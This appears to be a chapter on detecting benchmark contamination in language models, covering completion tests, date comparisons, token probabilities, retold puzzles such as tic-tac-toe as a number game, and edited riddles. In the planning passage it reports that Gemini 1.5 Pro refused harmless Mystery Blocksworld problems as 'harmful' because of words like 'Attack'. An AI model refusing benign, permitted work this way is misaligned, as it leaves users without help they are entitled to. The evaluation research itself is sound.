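An evaluator can also ask the model where a puzzle comes from and what its published solution is. The most useful questions are about arbitrary details that nobody could work out, such as a character's name in a particular book or a misprint in the standard text. Asking for the solution is less informative once the model has been shown the puzzle, because the model may solve it rather than recall the answer. Evaluators can also test for prior knowledge of a game by asking about a map or an item before play begins.

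A model's denial that it has seen a puzzle is weak evidence. Fascendini and colleagues excluded eight human responses because the participants already knew the riddle, but a language model has no comparable record of its training data. It may deny having seen a text that it can recite, or invent a source for a new puzzle. The evaluator therefore has to check the specific details it gives and ignore its general assurances.

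Sometimes a model reveals such knowledge without being asked. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids, where the rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The official test software sends the grids as arrays of digits, and its instructions mention neither ARC nor colors. Yet ARC Prize (2025), the organization that runs the benchmark, found the line "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Both colors match ARC's colors for those digits. Gemini had no obvious reason to mention colors, and a model that assigned ten colors to ten digits at random would get these two right on average once in 90 tries.

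ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data included plenty of ARC material. But the official scores come from private puzzles, so knowing the color code does not mean that the model had seen the answers. ARC Prize worries that the public puzzles are similar enough to the private ones that practicing on them raises the official scores. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), calls such effects new forms of contamination. ARC Prize could not tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it had helped.

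### Comparing items by date

A model's *training cutoff* is the date its training data ends. An evaluator can compare the model's scores on items published before and after that date, since the model cannot have memorized the later items from training. If the two groups are equally hard, a higher score on the older items suggests that seeing them in training helped.

The groups are often not equally hard. Given full problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH-500 and 7.0% on the new LiveMathBench. Most of that drop probably reflects harder problems rather than the loss of memorized answers, because the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B also fell, from 43.6% to 3.0%, and its pre-trained version had shown little sign of having memorized MATH-500.

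Two years of the same competition make a better match, but the results are still ambiguous. In a single run, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved four AIME problems from 2024 and five from 2025, which suggests no benefit from exposure. But averaged over 16 runs with some randomness, it scored 18.3% on 2024 and 6.9% on 2025. The Llama assistant also did worse on the later problems, scoring 5.4% on 2024 and 0.4% on 2025. Qwen lost more percentage points (about 11 against 5), but Llama lost a larger share of its score. With only 30 problems a year and scores this low, the comparison can't show how much exposure helped.

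Puzzle difficulty can change over time. Competition organizers may set harder problems as contestants improve, and benchmark builders often discard items that current models already solve. Famous puzzles have also been through a long selection, in which people retold the ones with a surprising but clear solution. A puzzle written last month hasn't been through that selection, so it may be dull, ambiguous or impossible.

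The dates can be misleading. A recent puzzle may be a reworked version of an old one, and a model with web access can look up a solution that appeared after its cutoff. An early date also does not guarantee that a model memorized an item. MinervaMath dates from 2022, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of its 272 problems when shown 60% of the text. The method hardly applies to the most famous puzzles, because they are older than every language model and have no newer counterparts unless somebody writes them.

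### Problems that had no published solution

The extreme case of a comparison by date is a problem that nobody had solved before the model did. In autumn 2026, people using general-purpose models solved dozens of historical ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), an AFP news report, describes how the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September.

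Church gave the model one prompt and one image, and it finished in six hours, according to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that the image was a blurry scan from a 1969 French army journal. The coded text had therefore been public for decades and may well have been in the model's training data, but nobody had published a full solution for the model to memorize.

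Without a published answer, an evaluator needs another way to check the result. Church argued that a wrong key would have almost no chance of producing coherent French that also fits the history. This argument works well for a letter of two dozen lines but is less convincing for a very short cipher, since several keys may yield readable text. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, and a reader responded with a link to a purported refutation.

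Unsolved problems in mathematics allow a stricter check, because the model has no finished proof to recall. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two independently written checkers accepted it the next day.

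These cases rule out recall of a finished answer, but the models could still have used known methods. Codebreaking techniques are centuries old and well documented, and Schneier attributes the models' success to their skill at searching and testing. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because they have less relevant data, which suggests that background knowledge matters a good deal.

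The Riemann proof also builds on earlier work, and Rubinstein's guide lists the published results that the proof uses. A month before Alpöge's announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that researchers had used AI to prove a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge says that he also guided the search toward a setting where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

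This shows that current models can do much more than recite solutions, but a model may still recite an answer it could have derived. The same model might work for hours on an unsolved cipher and answer a question about a farmer and a goat from memory.

### Probabilities and internal activity

A completion test loses much of its value as soon as the model picks one wrong word, because everything after that may diverge. Evaluators who can see a model's token probabilities have a more sensitive option. They supply the real text throughout and record the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the usual summary is the average

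(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

A model tends to assign higher probability to text it has memorized, but also to any text full of common phrases. The evaluator therefore needs a comparison, such as a fresh paraphrase of the same puzzle. Suppose a model gives each of 20 tokens a probability of 0.9 in the original and 0.6 in the paraphrase. The whole passage then has a probability of about 0.12 in the original and 0.00004 in the paraphrase. A gap that large would suggest the model has seen the original, unless the paraphrase is simply clumsier.

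Wu and colleagues examined the probabilities Qwen assigned to the numbers in its answers to 100 MATH-500 problems and 100 arithmetic problems they had generated. The probabilities were consistently high on MATH-500 and much more scattered on the arithmetic. The researchers took this as a sign that Qwen had memorized the MATH-500 answers, but a model can also be confident because a problem is easy. The arithmetic answers often ran to ten or more decimal places, so they would have been hard to predict anyway.

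The same probabilities may explain why random rewards helped. The training method limits how far one update can move a token's probability, here to about 20% of its starting value in either direction. A token that starts at 0.5 can move only between 0.4 and 0.6, but one that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which is above the highest possible probability, so the limit never stops it from rising. Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards therefore strengthen outputs that were already likely, which on a memorized problem means the memorized answer.

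These tests become less reliable after a model has further training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares detection results before and after reinforcement learning, and many of the scores are lower afterward, even when that training used only clean data. Developers use reinforcement learning to produce most reasoning models, so a low score on one of them, like a failed completion, doesn't prove that the model hasn't seen the solution.

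Researchers with access to a model's weights can also look at its internal activity. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) does this to look for the mechanism by which training with random rewards activates memorization shortcuts. To build a test from internal activity, researchers need examples they know the model memorized and others they know are new to it. If the memorized examples are also easier or more neatly worded, the test may detect that difference instead. Program-generated puzzles help because researchers can choose which ones the model trains on. They did this to build a classifier for knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth.

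## Retelling a puzzle while keeping its logic

An evaluator can usually assume that the most famous puzzles appeared in the model's training data. To test whether the model still succeeds without the familiar wording, the evaluator retells a puzzle and compares the model's scores on the two versions.

### Building a retold variant

The evaluator first formally specifies the puzzle's possible states, the moves allowed in each, the starting state and the goal. In the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle, the states are the ten safe arrangements and the moves are the crossings that connect them. Next, the evaluator replaces every name, object and action with a new one, as in the version with the guard and the three prisoners. Finally, a solver lists the solutions of both versions, and the evaluator checks that each solution of one translates into a solution of the other.

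The solver misses some mistakes because they come from what readers assume. Readers may assume that a prisoner can ride an elevator alone, though they would never assume that a cabbage can row a boat. The guard could then send Ana and Carl up one at a time and follow with Bruno, which takes three rides instead of seven. So people also have to read the new story and look for rules that it adds or removes by accident.

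Logic-grid puzzles are easier to convert because their clues are already close to formulas. In *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, Beyer and Reed (2025) turn a clue such as "the dog owner drinks coffee" into A = B, replace A and B with new items, and write the result as a sentence.

Sometimes a detail that looks superficial is part of a puzzle's logic. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition in which students work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from translated examples, by swapping letters in each language's spelling. In Turkish, the suffix meaning "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. Swapping single vowels at random would destroy this pattern and could make the problem unsolvable, so the researchers swapped whole pairs of vowels. Two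 medalists from the international competition checked a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved every problem in it.

The evaluator also has to choose the new vocabulary. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) rewrote the formal rules of 35 games in three ways, using numbered placeholders, unrelated dictionary words or random strings. Dictionary words have meanings that may mislead the model, and random strings are hard to tell apart.

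### Tic-tac-toe as a number game

Two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe in disguise, as a magic square shows:

| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal of the 3×3 magic square sums to 15, and no other set of three of its numbers does. Claiming a number is therefore the same as marking a square in tic-tac-toe. A player who holds 2 and 6 threatens to win with 7, just as a player with both top corners threatens to win by taking the square between them.

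The number game has a weakness as a test because it and the magic square are also well known. Adding 5 to every number makes the game less familiar. Players then choose from the numbers 6 to 14, and the target sum rises from 15 to 30 because each of the three numbers is 5 larger.

In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had nine models play both number games and ordinary tic-tac-toe. They also retold the first number game as a story in which two players each try to cross a river of width 15 in exactly three jumps, without using a length that either has already claimed. In every version, each model played 100 games against a perfect opponent, moving first in half of them. Rada and Lisý counted a move as optimal if a perfect player could have chosen it and ignored positions in which every legal move was equally good.

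The table gives the percentage of optimal moves. The figure in parentheses is the percentage of reasoning traces that named tic-tac-toe.

| Model | Ordinary tic-tac-toe | Numbers 1–9, target 15 | Numbers 6–14, target 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 88.8 (93) | 78.5 (42) | 84.4 (48) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 99.1 (92) | 99.1 (26) | 70.3 (19) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 90.1 (95) | 77.9 (54) | 83.5 (74) |
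| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 96.7 (59) | 97.1 (58) | 95.3 (86) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 100 (83) | 99.5 (41) | 100 (76) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 100 (100) | 98.6 (63) | 72.1 (44) |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 100 (58) | 99.5 (44) | 99.1 (71) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 (99) | 100 (83) | 100 (98) |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 100 (91) | 93.7 (28) | 95.9 (76) |

All nine models did at least as well on the first number game as on ordinary tic-tac-toe. A model that relied on remembered pictures of the board should have done much worse. Adding 5 made little difference to most models, but GPT-OSS fell 12 percentage points below its ordinary score and GPT-5 nano fell about 10. The drop for GPT-5 nano is less certain because the confidence intervals for its two scores overlap slightly. The river story also hardly affected most models, but it lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score by 25 points and Qwen's by 23. Different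 disguises lowered different models' scores, so an evaluator who tried only one could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about a particular model.

Rada and Lisý repeated the experiment with Nim, in which players take stones from piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 and whoever takes the last stone loses. The game has a short winning method based on writing the pile sizes in binary. The starting piles are 001, 011, 101 and 111, and each column contains an even number of ones. Except near the end of the game, a player who must move from such a position loses against perfect play. The disguised versions replaced the piles with light bulbs that players dim or with people running from danger, or had players add stones until the piles reached fixed sizes. Adding stones caused the most trouble, but even there the largest drop was only about six points, from 98.0% to 91.7% for GPT-OSS.

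### When a model sees through the disguise

The main weakness of retelling is that models can still recognize the original puzzle. On the first number game, six of the nine models named tic-tac-toe in more than 90% of their traces, although the prompt didn't mention it. A model that recognizes the game can translate the position into a grid, recall a good move and translate it back. Recall would then succeed almost as often on the retold variant as on the original, so a correct answer would again be weak evidence of real problem solving.

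Rada and Lisý acknowledge this problem but argue that recognition does not fully explain the results. When Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite played with a target of 30, it named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of its traces, yet 99.1% of its moves were optimal, so it must have played well in most of the positions where it did not name the game. GPT-OSS named tic-tac-toe in 74% of its traces on the river story but made more mistakes there than on the ordinary game. Models in the table that named the game more often did not reliably play better.

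This argument is suggestive but not decisive, because a model may recognize a game without writing its name, and traces are imperfect evidence of how a model reached its move. Tic-tac-toe is also small enough for a model to work out a good move by checking the possible replies. Good play on the disguised game therefore shows only that the model can play well without the familiar wording.

The models wrote more on the disguised versions. GPT-5.4 averaged 807 tokens per move on ordinary tic-tac-toe and 3,588 on the river story. Its share of optimal moves rose slightly, so scores alone would not have shown the extra work. The added text is consistent with either translating the game back into tic-tac-toe or working through unfamiliar rules from scratch.

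### New stories for puzzles about knowledge

Gabay and colleagues went further by varying the story and the logic separately. They used puzzles in which people reason about what others know. In the Muddy Children puzzle, each child can see every forehead except their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows their own state. If exactly two children are muddy, each of them sees one muddy forehead. When neither can answer in the first round, each realizes that they must be muddy too, and both answer in the second.

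Gabay and colleagues used three classic stories: Muddy Children, wise men with colored hats, and islanders with blue eyes. They added four new ones, about a safety inspection, a health screening, an Olympic qualifying round, and a singing contest. In the Olympic version, a coach gives each gymnast a list of who else reached the final, then announces that at least a certain number of the gymnasts did. As far as they could determine, nobody had published a puzzle of this kind with any of the four added stories.

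Each puzzle had ten characters, one of them played by the model. In the symmetric version, everyone could see everyone else. In the irregular version, the program decided at random who could see whom. There were 100 puzzles for each story in each version, or 1,400 in total. The researchers used the same underlying puzzles for every story, and a solver computed the correct answers. They always asked about the first round in which the model's character had enough information to answer, so the correct answer was yes or no, never "I don't know".

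The table gives F1 scores, averaged over yes and no answers. The F1 score for each answer combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how often it gives that answer when it should. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always said "I don't know" would score 0.

| Model | Classic stories, symmetric | New stories, symmetric | Classic stories, irregular | New stories, irregular |
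|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

With symmetric views, three of the four models did as well on the new stories as on the classic version, and GPT-5 nano did only slightly worse. These four had already shown they could solve the classic version. Gabay and colleagues left five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, out of the main comparison because they scored between 46% and 52% on Muddy Children, about what they would get by guessing yes or no. The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, which may have hurt any model running without a reasoning mode.

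All four models did much worse with irregular views. Gabay and colleagues attribute this partly to greater complexity and partly to a lack of templates, since published puzzles nearly always have symmetric views. They point out that a solver can work out both versions from first principles by listing every possible combination of muddy and clean children, then crossing out those that conflict with each round of answers.

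But the symmetric version also has a shortcut. If the father announces that at least *q* children are muddy and *k* actually are, the muddy children know their state in round *k* − *q* + 1. No such formula exists for irregular views. In the irregular puzzles, the characters are told that at least eight of the ten have the hidden property, which leaves 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 combinations. To use the answers from the first round, a solver that follows the full procedure must work out whether each of the ten characters would know their state in each combination, which takes 560 judgments. The answer also depends on a second round of elimination. A model that reasoned entirely from the rules but made occasional mistakes would also do much worse on these puzzles, so the drop alone cannot show that the models lacked a template.

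Comparing stories within the irregular version is more informative because their logic is identical, so difficulty cannot explain the difference in scores. GPT-5 scored 0.34 on the classic stories and 0.56 on the new ones. Gabay and colleagues suggest that the familiar settings triggered misleading associations, much as the smothered mate distracted chess experts from a shorter win. GPT-5 nano did better on the classic stories, and the other two models did only slightly better on the new ones.

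Shorter irregular puzzles would help separate the two explanations. If models failed even when a character could work out the answer in the first round, missing templates would be the more likely cause. An evaluator could also describe the elimination procedure in the prompt. A model that then succeeded had probably struggled mainly to find the method, while one that still failed probably could not carry out so many steps reliably.

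### Puzzles that became harder when retold

Earlier experiments with retold puzzles often found much larger losses. The best known used Blocksworld, a planning problem in which a hand moves one block at a time to rearrange stacks. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but gives the actions and facts unrelated names, an idea inspired by an older planning problem by Drew McDermott. In Blocksworld, the hand can pick up a block if nothing is on top of the block, the block is on the table and the hand is empty. In the disguised wording printed in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), a solver can "Attack" an object if "Province", "Planet" and "Harmony" hold, and the object is then in "Pain". Putting the block down is called "Succumb".

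According to *PlanBench* (2022), GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems in plain Blocksworld, but only 4.3% of 600 problems with these misleading names and 2% with random ones. *PlanBench* attributes the earlier successes to pattern matching, since real reasoning should still work when the names change.

Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, tested later models on the same problems. The best model without a reasoning mode solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but no such model reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% with the misleading names and 37.3% with random strings. The random-string score isn't strictly comparable with the others because the researchers also changed the prompt format. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery problems on the grounds that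 doing so would be harmful, perhaps because of words such as "Attack" and "Pain". Counting those refusals as planning errors would be a mistake.

Scores on disguised planning problems have since risen a great deal. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems of eight types, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and replaced every name with a random string. With the names replaced, the number of problems solved fell from 20 to none for GPT-4.1, from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek-R1, from 205 to 152 for GPT-5 and from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best conventional planning program solved 234 in both versions, because such programs ignore the meaning of names.

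In its traces, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognized four of the original problem types despite the random names, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, but it never recognized the other four. It solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the recognized types and from 141 to 134 on the others. If recognition had been helping it cope with the random names, it should have lost less on the types it recognized. The problems were also new, so recognizing the type could at most have given it a general strategy, such as putting all the blocks on the table before building the new stacks.

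Beyer and Reed's results point more clearly to memorization, at least in older models. They disguised two famous logic-grid puzzles, the Zebra and Einstein puzzles, in which a solver uses clues to work out who lives in each of five houses, what they drink, which pet they own and so on. In some versions they replaced between one and five of the categories, for example turning drinks into hobbies. In another they kept the categories but changed the items, for example turning yellow into azure. They scored each model by the share of the 25 grid cells it filled correctly. Random guessing within each category would average 20%.

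GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were nearly perfect on the original Einstein puzzle. Their scores fell close to chance when Beyer and Reed replaced all five categories, and also when they replaced only the items. The new words were ordinary English, so unfamiliar vocabulary is unlikely to explain the drop. DeepSeek-R1 did well until more than two categories were changed. In the answers they examined, it filled in the unchanged rows perfectly but made mistakes in the changed ones. The clues link items from different rows, so a model that deduced the positions would be unlikely to make mistakes only in the changed rows. The answers look more like a memorized solution with gaps where the new items belong.

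The experiment was small, with two source puzzles and three disguised versions of each kind. Unexpectedly, most models did better on the Zebra puzzle after Beyer and Reed rewrote its clues in a uniform style, before replacing any items. They tested this rewritten version on its own, so they could separate the improvement from the effect of the new items.

On the disguised linguistics problems, the best score fell from about 0.59 to 0.48, but this drop has a different explanation. Khouja and colleagues also tested four models on five problems that were not yet online, and all four still did worse on the disguised versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning fell from 0.25 to 0.20. These models could not have memorized the answers, but they may have known something about the languages. When the researchers removed the examples needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still answered some of them.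 In one case it correctly translated an English sentence into Welsh, using its knowledge of Welsh rather than a memory of the puzzle. A model that relies on outside knowledge can therefore score lower after a retelling even if it has never seen the problem.

### Measuring the cost of strange vocabulary

New vocabulary can make a puzzle harder even for a solver who has never seen the original. A person reading Mystery Blocksworld has to keep remembering that "Succumb" means putting a block down, and may get it wrong each time. Evaluators need to measure how much the new vocabulary lowers scores before they attribute a drop to the lack of a memorized solution.

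One way to check whether a disguise makes a puzzle harder is to give both versions to people. Khouja and colleagues randomly assigned 172 people to original or disguised versions of six of the easier linguistics problems, after excluding languages that an online translator would have made easy. People scored about six percentage points lower on the disguised versions, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). On the same problems, the models' average score fell by 8.6 points, but the reasoning models' score fell by only 5.8. The added difficulty of strange spelling could therefore account for the reasoning models' entire loss on these easier problems.

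Unusual words may also cause a language model trouble that people do not have, because its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can break them into unhelpful pieces. Khouja and colleagues tested this by forcing a multilingual model to read the foreign words one character at a time, but its scores did not improve on either version. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) describes a similar check, after researchers had replaced a programming language's keywords with rare symbols. When they switched to symbols that each took up a single token, GPT-4o mini's accuracy went from 8.4% to 7.0%, still far below its accuracy with the normal keywords. Tokenization was therefore probably not the main problem in either study.

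An evaluator can also use control questions that are as unfamiliar as the main task but much easier. Wu, Qiu and colleagues developed such controls for tasks with altered rules in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). When they asked models to add in base 9, for example, they also asked which number comes after a given one. A model that does not carry at the right point has not understood the notation, so its failure at addition is weak evidence about its ability to add. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did substantially worse on the altered tasks than on the original ones.

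The same idea works for retold puzzles. In the number game with a target of 30, an evaluator could ask which number would win for a player who holds 6 and 10 (the answer is 14). In Mystery Blocksworld, the evaluator could ask which facts are true after a single "Attack". Świechowski and colleagues similarly asked models for the state of a game after one move. With the original names, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a completely correct state 95.6% of the time. Asking the same easy questions in both vocabularies shows how much the new names reduce accuracy when almost no problem solving is involved.

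Strange names that rarely cause mistakes on easy questions can still cause most attempts at a long puzzle to fail. Suppose they cause a mistake in 1% of steps and any mistake ruins the solution. A 16-step plan would be free of these mistakes about 85% of the time, but a 100-step plan only about 37% of the time. A model could score 99% on the control and still fail most of the long problems through translation errors alone. The evaluator should therefore include controls of several lengths. For example, the model can be given a plan and asked to report the final state, which requires the same bookkeeping but no search for a solution.

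The controls cannot settle every case, because some models may translate a retold puzzle back to the original before solving it. Wu, Qiu and colleagues discuss this possibility with melodies. A musician asked for the seventh note of a well-known tune in an unusual key may recall the note in the usual key and then shift it. A model that does the same may score lower because of the extra step. But a model that could work directly in the new key would not need that step, so the lower score may still be a sign that the model depends on the familiar version.

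## Editing a puzzle so that the known answer becomes wrong

A retold variant has the same answer as the original puzzle, so a model that recognizes the original can still succeed by recall. But a model that recites the old answer gets an answer-changing variant wrong, so the evaluator can learn from wrong answers as well as right ones.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, give the example of 100 closed lockers. In the original puzzle, one person opens every locker, a second closes every second locker, a third changes every third locker (opening it if closed, closing it if open), and so on until 100 people have walked past. Each locker changes once for every divisor of its number, so it ends up open only if that number has an odd number of divisors. Only square numbers do, so 10 lockers end up open. In the edited version, only the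 first two people walk past, so 50 lockers stay open. Google's Gemini answered 10 to both versions.

A careless solver might answer 49 or 51 but is unlikely to answer 10. In a hypothetical example, a model that relies on recall gives the original answer, 10, to the edited puzzle in 85% of trials, the correct answer, 50, in 10% and another wrong answer in 5%. A model that reasons gives these answers in 1%, 90% and 9% of trials. If the two kinds of model are equally likely at the start, an answer of 10 lowers the probability that the model is reasoning to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.85) ≈ 0.01, while any other wrong answer raises it to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.05) ≈ 0.64. An evaluator who recorded only that the answer was wrong would get 0.1 in both cases.

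If a solver gives the original puzzle's answer to the edited version, this suggests memorization only if the solver is unlikely to reach that answer in some other way. A yes-or-no puzzle has just one wrong answer, so any mistake leads to it, and the evaluator has to check the solver's working for details that belong only to the original.

### The chameleon puzzle

An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. Can they all end up the same color?

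Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2. Adding 2 to a count changes its remainder on division by 3 in the same way as subtracting 1, so every meeting shifts all three remainders equally, and remainders that start out different stay different. The starting counts, 13, 15 and 17, leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2. If all 45 chameleons were the same color, the counts would be 45, 0 and 0, and all three remainders would be 0, so the answer is no.

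Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15, so the purple and yellow chameleons can now pair off. Their 15 meetings turn 30 chameleons maroon, which makes 47 with the 17 that were already maroon. The answer is therefore yes, and finding it doesn't require remainders.

Gemini 1.5 Pro still answered no. It set up the remainders as in the original proof but miscalculated the remainder for 47 as 1 instead of 2, which made an all-maroon island look impossible. OpenAI's o1 answered yes but also worked with remainders. It found that maroon was the only color they allowed and concluded that the chameleons could all turn maroon. That doesn't follow, because passing the remainder test doesn't prove that some series of meetings leads to that color. Its solution never included the pairing that makes the edited puzzle easy. An evaluator who checked only the final answer would have counted this as a success.

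### Famous puzzles made trivial

Malek and colleagues built 97 such pairs from puzzles common on the internet, editing each one by hand to make the answer obvious. Four people marked the models' answers. For 64 of the trivialized variants, they also produced a version with a different story but the same logic. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team.

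The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the gap in percentage points. (The gaps are differences between the published scores. The range in the paper's text, 9.1 to 54, does not match them.)

| Model | 97 originals | 97 trivialized variants | Gap | 64 trivialized variants | Same 64, retold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 13.4 | 75 | 80 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 26.9 | 50 | 59 |
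| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 27.8 | 67 | 73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 28.8 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 30.9 | 55 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 41 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | 36.1 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 40.3 | 53 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 55.7 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | 61.9 | – | – |

Every model did worse on the easier puzzles. A solver that worked out each answer would have done better on them, so even equal scores would have raised suspicion of memorization.

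The annotators also looked for wrong or superfluous material that a model had carried over from the original. They found it in 38 of o1's 97 solutions, 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 80 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. In 22 of o1's solutions, the answer was wrong and the working matched the original's solution almost exactly. Across the eight models they annotated, between 73% and 91% of each model's wrong answers contained carried-over material. They left out o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which often gave only a final answer.

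Recalled material did not always lead to a wrong answer. GPT-4o solved 19 of the trivialized variants, and 13 of those solutions contained material from the original. Identifying recalled material requires judgment, though, since checking remainders could come from the chameleon proof or just be a sensible way to begin.

Sometimes a wrong answer clearly comes from the original puzzle. In one edited puzzle, two ducks are in front of a chicken, two are behind it and one is to its left. The original has no chicken, and its answer is three ducks. o1 also answered three for the edited version, explaining that "the chicken" was the nickname of one of the ducks. A wrong answer can also come from a different puzzle. In one example, a man in a dark room has blue, black and red socks and needs one sock for each foot, so he must take two. o1 answered four, which is the solution to a well-known puzzle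 about getting a matching pair from three colors.

Models still made errors of this kind in 2026. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes a variant in which switching is the wrong choice, but several models recommended it.

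The retold versions help separate the effect of familiar wording from the difficulty of the question. Malek and colleagues tested nine models on them (the eight in the table and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking), and all nine did better on the retold trivialized puzzles than on the trivialized puzzles that still resembled the famous ones. GPT-4o gained 19 points. The five-point gain for o3 amounts to about three puzzles and could easily be chance.

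The way the researchers chose the items exaggerates this difference. They told the people writing the edits to try again if an edit did not fool large models, which lowers scores on the trivialized variants. They also kept a retold version only if the model that wrote it could solve it, which raises scores on the retold ones. Because the edits were selected for fooling models, the 97 pairs cannot show how often models fail on trivialized puzzles in general. An evaluator who wants to measure that should finish the edits before showing any of them to a model.

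On the 64 puzzles, o1 solved 77% of the originals, 50% of the trivialized variants and 59% of the variants retold without the familiar wording. Retelling recovered only nine of the 27 points lost. o1 may still have recognized some of the retold puzzles, or some of the questions may be less obvious than their writers thought.

### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini and colleagues compared people with models that answered almost immediately. They ran no model in reasoning mode, so their results don't show how the same models would respond with time to work.

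The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because his horse is named Sunday. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, which needs no special explanation. Nine models answered each of the 60 items ten times, with a one-sentence explanation. The researchers also gave 100 adults three original and three edited riddles each, on paper and without a time limit.

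The models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the edited versions, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%. The human scores rule out the simplest alternative explanation for the models' drop, that the editing made the riddles harder. People had one advantage, though, because they saw several items in a row and could notice that some had no trick, while the models saw each item separately.

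The next table adds the results of the completion test, in which the models tried to continue each riddle from its first 40%. All figures are percentages.

| Solver | Riddles completed nearly word for word | Riddles solved | Edited riddles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
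| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
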